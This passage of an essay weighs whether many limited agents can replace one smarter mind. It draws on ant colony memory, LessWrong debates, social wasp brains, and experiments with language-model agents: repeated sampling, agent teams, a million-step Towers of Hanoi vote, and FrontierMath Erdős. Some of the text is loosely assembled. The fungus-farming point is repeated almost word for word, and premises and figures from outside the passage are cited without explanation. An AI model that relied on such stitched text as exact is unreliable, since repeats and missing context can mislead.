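More importantly, none of those synapses connects one ant to another. In a human brain, about 200 million nerve fibres join the left and right halves alone, whereas two ants can exchange only a few scents and taps of the antennae. A scout may use thousands of neurons to judge a nest, but the ant she recruits learns little more than where it is.

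Signals also travel much more slowly between ants than between neurons. An impulse can cross a human brain in a few hundredths of a second. Leafcutters may work 100 metres from their nest, and an ant walking 3 centimetres a second needs nearly an hour to carry information back. In an hour, neurons firing 100 times a second could complete a chain of 360,000 steps. This is close to the worst case, since ants standing side by side react within seconds, but even one second is enough time for 100 of those steps.

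Brains learn largely by strengthening or weakening particular synapses. Solé, Moses and Forrest (2019), in *Liquid brains, solid brains*, call a brain "solid" because its connections last, and an ant colony "liquid" because its members move around and have no stable links. An ant that meets a nestmate now may not meet her again for days, so the colony has no lasting link between them to strengthen.

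A colony can still remember things in other ways. Piñero and Solé compare colonies, immune systems and ordinary neural networks mathematically and find that they share key properties despite their physical differences. According to CEAB-CSIC, a Spanish research centre, the ants' movement keeps a colony connected and spreads information through it.

The biologist Deborah Gordon found evidence of such a memory in harvester ants. For several days, she blocked their trails or left toothpicks that workers had to clear away. After she stopped, the colonies behaved for a time as if she were still disturbing them. Ants had changed jobs and places in the nest, and the pattern of who met whom took a while to return to normal.

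This is a real memory that no single ant has, but it stores simple information, such as how many workers should be doing each job. A brain can adjust trillions of synapses separately, which lets it store a face, a route or a proof. Individual ants hold most of a colony's detailed knowledge and can't pass much of it on.

### Can many minds simulate one?

In 2011, members of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, considered entering a contest in which each program commanded a colony of simulated ants. In the comments on the announcement, *ai challenge ants*, commenters disagreed about whether a colony can do anything a single mind can't.

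One commenter admired how real ants cross a river by building bridges out of leaves and each other, although no ant can comprehend a river. Another, lavalamp, replied that a single mind controlling all the ants could never do worse, because it could always simulate the rules each ant follows. He said the ants could not simulate a single large mind, partly because they would not have all its information. He compared dividing the work among ants to writing a chess program with a separate AI for each piece.

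The first half of his claim, that one mind can simulate many agents, is true if the mind has enough capacity. His opponent pointed out that any mind has limited resources. A person could not follow every neuron in even one ant's brain, but she wouldn't need to if a few rules described the ant's behaviour well enough. Dreyer and colleagues used such rules to reproduce the carrying groups on a computer.

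The mind also has to know which rules are good. One entrant had complete control of his ants, but this was not enough for him to work out what orders to give. He complained that his first program, whose ants walked straight ahead and turned 5% of the time or when they hit a wall, kept beating his cleverer ones.

In the contest, a program received all its ants' information every turn and had time to process it before the next one. The controller of a real colony would have to wait for information, and the ants would have to wait for orders, whereas an ant acting on her own can respond at once. So one mind can do at least as well as the colony only if information reaches it quickly and with little effort.

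None of this counts against the substitution claim, which requires a group to match one superior mind rather than beat every possible mind. Lavalamp's objection that separate agents can't simulate a unified mind would undermine the claim if it were right. But no neuron has all the information in a brain either, as his opponent argued by citing the "society of mind", Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple agents.

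Lavalamp replied that agents with simultaneous access to the same information would no longer be separate. This makes his claim hard to disprove, because any group that communicated well enough to match a single mind might no longer count as a group.

Animals can carry out at least the basic steps of a computation. In 2011 Yukio-Pegio Gunji and two colleagues used swarms of soldier crabs as logic gates, the building blocks of computer circuits. When two swarms collide, they merge and move off in a new direction, so the exit they take depends on whether crabs came in by one entrance or both. Real crabs formed a reliable OR gate and a less reliable AND gate. With enough gates of the right kinds, animals could in principle run any program, as people can with pencil and paper.

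However, the researchers had designed the corridors, and the crabs only moved through them. It would also take 344,000 ants, each doing one operation a second, more than 900 years to simulate one second of human thought, based on Yudkowsky's figure for the speed of a brain.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides nearly agreed. Lavalamp accepted that agents with extremely fast communication would approach the performance of a unified mind, and that a mind with poor internal communication would perform like separate agents. He guessed that communication within a human brain is more than ten times better than among ants. His opponent saw no reason in principle why a colony couldn't be intelligent enough to make tools. That may be true of a hypothetical colony, but existing ones communicate far too slowly and narrowly to be good evidence for it.

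### What evolution had already worked out

Leafcutter ants farm a fungus for food. They cut up leaves, chew them to a pulp and feed the pulp to the fungus. They also weed the garden and use bacteria that live on their bodies to protect it from a parasitic mould. No colony devised these practices, though it would be a remarkable feat of collective intelligence if one had.

Leafcutter ants farm fungus, but no colony devised the practice. Ted Schultz and his colleagues estimated from genetic evidence in 2024 that ants began farming fungus about 66 million years ago. A young leafcutter queen inherits the behaviour and carries a pellet of fungus from her mother's nest in a pocket in her mouth. Her first workers tend the garden without being taught.

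A colony works out much less during its own lifetime. Ridley, Howse and Jackson (1996) gave leafcutters plant material containing a chemical that harms their fungus but that the ants don't notice. The ants carried it home at first, then rejected it for weeks. So a colony can learn which leaves are bad for its garden, but it already has the garden and a tendency to stop bringing in whatever damages it.

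The rest came from natural selection, and even a few simple rules can be the result of an enormous number of trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a million colonies were alive at any time and that a new generation replaced them every ten years. Over 66 million years, more than six trillion colonies would have farmed in slightly different ways, and those that farmed badly would have left fewer descendants.

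The steps may not have required much from individual ants either. Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012) argue in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* that some major innovations of social insects may require little information-processing and only minor changes to the nervous system.

Fungus farming therefore gives some support to premise 2, that finding a way to divide a problem doesn't require a mind that grasps the whole. Natural selection produced a working division of labour without a mind. But it took millions of years and could keep only changes that helped ants reproduce, so a group with a new problem and a deadline can't rely on it. The piano-movers puzzle is better evidence of what a colony can do by itself, because the ants had evolved rules for carrying but not a solution to that maze.

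### Why ants have little to argue about

Evolution also gave the ants in a colony nearly the same interests. Most workers never reproduce, so a worker passes on her genes mainly by helping the queen produce more offspring. If the queen has mated with only one male, sisters share three quarters of their genes on average, compared with half for human sisters. Yong (2015) explains in *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects* that members of these giant families don't need to keep track of shifting alliances, manage conflicts or manipulate one another, as baboons and people do.

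This removes many of the coordination problems that human groups face. A scout gains nothing by exaggerating the quality of a nest, so other ants don't have to check whether she is lying. Ants don't have to negotiate pay or decide who deserves credit for finding food. In this respect an ant colony is more like a brain than a company is, since the neurons in one brain don't compete to reproduce.

Workers in a colony don't always share the same interests. In some ant, bee and wasp species, workers lay their own eggs, which other workers eat. Queens of many species, including leafcutters, mate with several males, so some workers are only half-sisters. Even workers with the same goal can get in each other's way. Fire ants trying to bring the same piece of food home may pull it in different directions.

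The LessWrong post *of birds and bees* proposes a different reason for the success of insect societies. It argues that less intelligent units can form a better collective because complex ones fit together less well. Honeybees will swarm a hornet scouting their hive, while a flock of birds flies away from a larger attacker, even though each bird is far smarter than a bee.

Several commenters replied that the bees cooperate because they share a hive and a queen, not because they are stupid. A bird that attacks a hawk risks its own chance to reproduce for the benefit of unrelated birds. One commenter predicted that among groups with equally shared interests, those with smarter members would do better. The post's author answered that a mass attack would be safe enough to benefit every bird. But many small birds do mob hawks and owls, so the original contrast is weaker than it looks. Shared interests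 explain the cooperation better, so a group of people with conflicting interests could not expect to coordinate as easily as ants do, even if it copied their methods.

### Smaller mushroom bodies in social wasps

If colonies do some of their members' thinking, social insects might manage with smaller brains. This is the reverse of the social brain hypothesis, which holds that living in groups favours larger brains because animals have to deal with rivals and allies. Baboons, for example, live in bigger groups than bushbabies and have bigger brains.

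In *Distributed cognition and social brains* (2015), O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues tested the idea on wasps. They measured the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures involved in learning and memory, in six solitary species and 23 that live in colonies. The social wasps had smaller mushroom bodies for the size of their brains. In Drexel University's *Do Insect Societies Share Brain Power?*, O'Donnell suggests that insects in a colony can invest less in their own brains because they rely on their group mates.

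Among the social wasp species, O'Donnell and colleagues found no link between investment in the mushroom bodies and either colony size or the division into queens and workers. This contradicts Yong's report that these brain regions shrank as colonies got bigger. The difference they found was between solitary and social species. The results don't fit the idea that each additional nestmate takes over a little more of a wasp's thinking, because we would then expect species with larger colonies to have smaller mushroom bodies.

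The evidence from other insects is confusing. In *Parasitoidism, not sociality, is associated with the evolution of elaborate mushroom bodies*, Farris and Schulmeister (2010) link these brain structures to wasps that lay their eggs in or on other insects, a way of life that arose long before large colonies. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) studied 11 species with similar diets. Species with larger colonies did not have larger brains for their body size, and their brains did not use more energy.

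In their review of earlier work, Perl and colleagues note that among some ants and bees, more social species have larger brains, while some fungus-growing ants have smaller ones. They call the evidence equivocal.

The size of a brain region is also a "blunt tool", as O'Donnell told Yong. A social wasp may need smaller mushroom bodies because her nestmates do some of her thinking, because she has fewer rivals, or because she specialises in fewer tasks. Even if the first explanation is right, the study would show only that members of a group can manage with less intelligence than they would need alone. It would not show whether the group can do anything that would otherwise require a much more intelligent animal.

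### Intelligence that doesn't resemble ours

It may be unfair to judge a colony by how closely it resembles a human mind. The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, argues that good problem-solving is common in nature and need not look like human intelligence. Insects can learn from one another, use tools and recognise individuals. Researchers have repeatedly proposed that some ability is unique to humans, then found it in other animals.

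On her account, animals evolve particular skills when the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Some solitary cactus bees feed on a single kind of flower, and inherit the ability to recognise and handle it. A bumblebee has to learn about flowers by trial and error, which takes time and leads to mistakes, but she can feed on many kinds. The cactus bee is better off as long as her environment stays the same.

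Skills of this kind can be very narrow. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own by subtle differences, but once the egg hatches, they feed a chick that looks nothing like theirs. Their defence against the eggs works so well that they have rarely needed a defence against the chicks.

Dornhaus also argues that intelligence can be distributed, since the parts of a nervous system solve problems by interacting, with no part in charge. She says insect colonies reach a consensus in much the same way as a brain. A colony that finds the best nest has therefore solved a problem, even though no ant understood the solution.

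This is a good defence of colonies as problem-solvers, but it supports the substitution claim less than it seems to. Dornhaus considers human-like intelligence unique on Earth. She attributes it to an exceptional combination of flexible behaviour, abstract thought and life in large, cooperative societies, where people can build on what earlier generations learned. Building a rocket or discovering a law of physics depends on those abilities. If problem-solving skills are as specialised as she says, an ant colony's success at choosing nests gives us little reason to expect it to succeed at anything its ancestors never had to do.

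### Why no colony could build a rocket

Premise 1 of the argument for numbers requires every part of the problem to be within a modest agent's reach, and it is the first premise to fail for ants building a rocket. Apollo's workers did not need to understand the whole rocket, but a machinist making a valve had to compare a piece of metal with a drawing of something that didn't exist yet. An ant responds to what she can smell and touch. Ants can build elaborate nests this way because each ant's work prompts the next ant to act. Nothing about a half-finished valve would prompt an ant to widen the opening by a tenth of a millimetre.

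Dividing the work much more finely, until each step is as simple as moving a grain, might rescue premise 1. De Prony did something similar when he reduced logarithms to addition. But premise 2 would then fail, because whoever planned those billions of movements would have to understand rockets. Evolution couldn't replace the planner, because a quarter of a rocket would give a colony nothing that helped it reproduce, whereas early forms of fungus farming gave ants some food.

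Colonies do best on premise 3, the effort of checking and combining the parts, because their shared interests make cooperation easy. They are also good at checking solutions to the problems they normally face, since an ant can judge a nest by walking into it. But an exploding engine could have hundreds of causes. Leafcutters can connect a sick garden with the leaves they brought in recently, but nothing suggests that they could connect an explosion with a design decision made months before.

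Premise 4 fails too, because the chain of discoveries is too long for a colony's lifetime. People took thousands of years to get from smelting copper to building rocket engines, and each generation learned from earlier ones. A harvester ant colony lasts 20 to 30 years, and a leafcutter colony often less. When a young leafcutter queen flies off to start a new colony, she takes her genes and a pellet of fungus, but her mother's workers have no way to tell her what they learned.

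## Tests with many language-model agents

With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers can vary the number of agents and their ability separately. They can run one copy of a model or ten thousand, then give the same problems to a more capable model. They can also measure how much computation the agents use, so they can compare many weak agents with one strong agent that uses the same amount.

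### Repeated attempts by a weaker model

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the simplest test of this kind. They gave a model each problem many times, with enough randomness that its answers varied, and counted how often at least one answer was right. The title refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce any given text.

One of their problem sets was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, repaired 43%. These models are now far behind the best, but the comparison is still the right kind of test for the substitution claim, because the weaker model made the many attempts.

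If every fault had been equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts would give DeepSeek's model a 58% success rate after five attempts. It reached about 30%, probably because it could repair some faults almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts helped only with the faults in between.

The 56% also depended on the tests supplied with each fault. A repaired program had to pass them, so a computer could pick out a repair that worked. The tests came from programmers who had already fixed the fault, and a team facing a new one would rarely have tests as good.

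Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on mathematical word problems. With 100 attempts per problem, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so for 98.4%. But a user has to choose one answer to each problem without knowing which are right. The researchers tried majority votes and a second model that scored the answers, and both methods failed to pick a right answer for most problems. The largest improvement from the extra attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

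### Small and large models at the same cost

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo claims that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. He argues that the parts of a single mind have developed to fit closely together, while separate minds cooperate more loosely. Nobody can test this on people, but AI researchers can run a similar test with models of different sizes.

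Brown and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 70 billion. The larger model needs roughly nine times as much computation per word, so the smaller one can make about nine attempts with the computation the larger one uses for one. When both models used the same total computation, the smaller one found right answers to more problems on two sets of word problems and one set of formal proofs. The larger model almost always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

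The result for formal proofs is the most useful of the smaller model's three wins, because a computer can check a proof. On the word problems, the researchers credited the model with right answers that it had no reliable way to identify. The copies also worked separately, so the test doesn't show what they could do together. Still, it suggests that whether one large model beats several small ones depends on the task.

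Repeated attempts did not help every weak model. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

More capable models run into a similar limit on harder problems. *less than 70 percent of frontiermath is within reach for todays models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The institute concluded that another hundred attempts would not reveal many more problems that GPT-5 could solve. Even when it pooled those runs with others from many models, it expected the share of problems solved in at least one run to level off below 70%.

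According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier by September 2026. The tests were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but a better model seems to have passed a limit that older models could not pass with more attempts.

### Teams that divide the work

An *agent*, in AI research, is a language model that can act as well as write, for instance by searching the web or running code, and that receives the results before it acts again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

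- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the task, checks the others' work and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with one another in rounds.
- A hybrid team has a leader, but its members can also talk to one another directly.

The researchers tested these structures with nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. They gave a team and a single agent the same total number of reasoning rounds, so a team could not do better just by using more rounds. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much better or worse the teams did relative to it.

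| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a video game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, so adding agents gave no general advantage. More agents helped greatly with financial analysis, where centralised teams raised the success rate to 63.1%. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the leader could then combine their findings. A single agent had to study these in turn and ran out of rounds before getting far with any of them.

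The planning task came from the game Minecraft, in which players make objects by combining materials. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the list of available materials to another and making the wall to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up effort that the team needed for thinking.

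Teams could not gain from a task like this because its steps had to be done in order. That alone doesn't explain why they lost so much, since a sequence of three steps takes a team no longer than it takes one agent. The loss came from coordination overhead and a bad division of the work, and a sensible leader would have left the whole job to one agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because the leader caught some mistakes. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. But teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed at 63% of tasks on average and single agents at 53.4%. When the researchers took other measures of coordination into account, error amplification did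 not significantly predict how well a team did.

Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. This somewhat supports the claim that many modest agents can replace individual intelligence, since teams helped most where individuals were weak. But the pattern is rough, because single agents succeeded well under 45% of the time at computer administration and teams hardly helped there.

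On the financial task, teams of the weaker performers beat the stronger performers working alone. Anthropic's models succeeded 28% of the time alone and about 64% of the time in centralised teams, while OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5% of the time alone. The figures are approximate, since the results reported for the three companies' teams average more than the 63.1% reported for all of them together. They still support the weak reading for a task that divides easily.

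None of these teams had more than four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures how many tokens (words or pieces of words) larger teams of agents process when they build software. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. Beyond eight, the total number of tokens therefore grew faster than the number of agents, as Brooks would have expected. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, but they didn't necessarily produce the best software.

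### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used far more agents on an entirely sequential task, the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

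Earlier tests had found that the leading models could usually manage five or six disks alone, but hardly ever many more. An agent that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has a 37% chance of getting through the first thousand without an error, and practically no chance of getting through a million. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by giving each agent a single move:

1. An agent receives the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the positions that result.
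2. At least two more agents answer the same question separately.
3. A program discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because agents that ramble are more likely to be confused.
4. The program keeps asking new agents until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning answer gives the positions for the next move, and new agents take over.

If each agent is right with probability p, the errors are independent and there is only one tempting wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k gives the right move with probability:

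1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.999 and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the group has a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves without error. Longer tasks don't need many more agents per move, because the required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The group solved the whole puzzle perfectly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The model's errors were nearly independent. When the researchers tested it twice on 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, it made repeated mistakes on a few moves, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

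The Minecraft teams did badly on sequential tasks, but these agents did well on one because they lost no information when they handed over the work. A short list of positions contained everything the next agent needed to know, and the agents checked every move by voting. Meyerson and colleagues also let the group use more computation than one agent would. The extra agents made each step more reliable, but the group still had to take a million steps in order.

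The main objection is that the researchers gave the agents the method. Each agent only had to apply a known strategy to one position, which a short computer program could also have done. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they tested only execution (following a plan) and not insight (coming up with one). They add that models usually propose this strategy when not given one. This only partly answers the objection, because the puzzle is famous and many textbooks contain its solution.

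The agents were therefore in much the same position as the people in de Prony's third section, who completed his tables by adding and subtracting. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried a version in which agents propose and vote on ways to split a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, though textbooks also show how to split multiplication into simple steps. They regard it as an open question whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly divide, yet they also claim that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for superintelligent systems. Their experiment can't support that claim, because the researchers had already divided the task, which is the work that premise 2 is about.

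### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Nobody can give agents the method for a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

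Lean gives the agents a nearly perfect way to check proofs, so conditions for repeated attempts are nearly ideal. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. For one earlier result, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each made one attempt at all 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none.

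Epoch AI then let Astra make more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Astra solved three more conjectures, bringing its total to five. It solved the original two in all ten attempts at them, and the three new ones in four of ten attempts. It made 172 attempts at the remaining conjectures without solving any. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Every solution to the three new conjectures cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384. So Astra seems to have gained at least as much from working longer on each attempt as from making more attempts. This supports giving a capable agent more time, but it is little evidence about whether many weaker agents could replace one.

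The results also do not show what the four weaker models could do with more money, since Epoch AI reports larger budgets only for Astra. The $220,000 would pay for more than 700 further attempts at $300 each. If a weaker model had a 1% chance of solving one of Astra's conjectures on each attempt, at least one of 700 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But we cannot tell from a single failed attempt per conjecture whether the model's chance is 1% or zero.

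Weaker models may be able to do more than these scores suggest. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a claim that Sol and Fable both reproduced one of Astra's earlier results in an ordinary chat, once people knew to ask for it. But it helps a lot to know that a problem can be solved and whether the answer is yes or no. The weaker models may have been able to find the proof but not to tell which of many open problems was worth the effort.

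Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Astra's failure to solve a conjecture therefore doesn't mean that the conjecture was out of reach. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people who announce such results often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what they spent, so we can't tell from the release whether numbers or ability made the difference.

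The benchmark also offers a little evidence on teamwork, because its software lets an agent delegate parts of the job to subagents. In an earlier test on a different set of open conjectures, agents with this software did no better than simple ones. The designers kept the software in case future models use it better.

### Whether more varied teams would do better

The teams in these experiments mostly consisted of copies of one model, which are likely to get stuck in the same places. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. They expect a varied group to explore more possible solutions, and to include both cautious agents that keep its conclusions accurate and bolder ones that look for something new. Daniel Singer is the philosopher who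 defended Hong and Page's simulation against Thompson.

They also think such a group would be slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right. A more uniform profession might have abandoned the idea.

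Singer and Garzino Demo's case for groups of AI agents relies heavily on Hong and Page's theorem. The theorem assumes that some agent can always make progress, which is especially doubtful for unsolved problems. They also claim that working in groups involves less overhead for AI agents than for people. Kim and colleagues found that the overhead could still be high, with teams using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. But each of those teams ran on one model, so the results don't rule out benefits from combining different models.

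Ngo makes a more ambitious argument from human history. He writes that the cultural evolution of millions of humans, rather than any single clever one, put chimpanzees at a disadvantage, and he expects copies of an AI to become more productive by sharing what they learn. James Evans, who helped study how team size affects scientific papers, makes a related argument with colleagues in a 2026 essay in *Science*.

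The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. As he summarises the argument, people together can solve problems no individual could, so interacting AI agents should be able to do the same. Holme objects that groups can also become more stupid, and he cites the diminishing returns from academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with numbers. He suggests that a surplus of intelligence over stupidity may have produced the knowledge now used to train AI, but that the two may since have come into balance. In that case, neither people nor AI agents would get much further by working together.

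Holme admits that nobody knows whether this is true, and harder problems could also explain the diminishing returns. His stronger point, an objection to the analogy, is that language models have already learned from accumulated human culture, so they may have less to gain from forming a society than early humans did.

Ngo's best argument for collectives, which doesn't depend on the analogy, is that a group can change how its members work together, while a single mind can't easily rearrange its own parts. One commenter doubted that a single AI would be so hard to modify. Still, if a group of modest agents could find a better organisation for itself, it would satisfy premise 2 without help from a superior mind. Kim's and Meyerson's teams chose the organisation themselves in their experiments.
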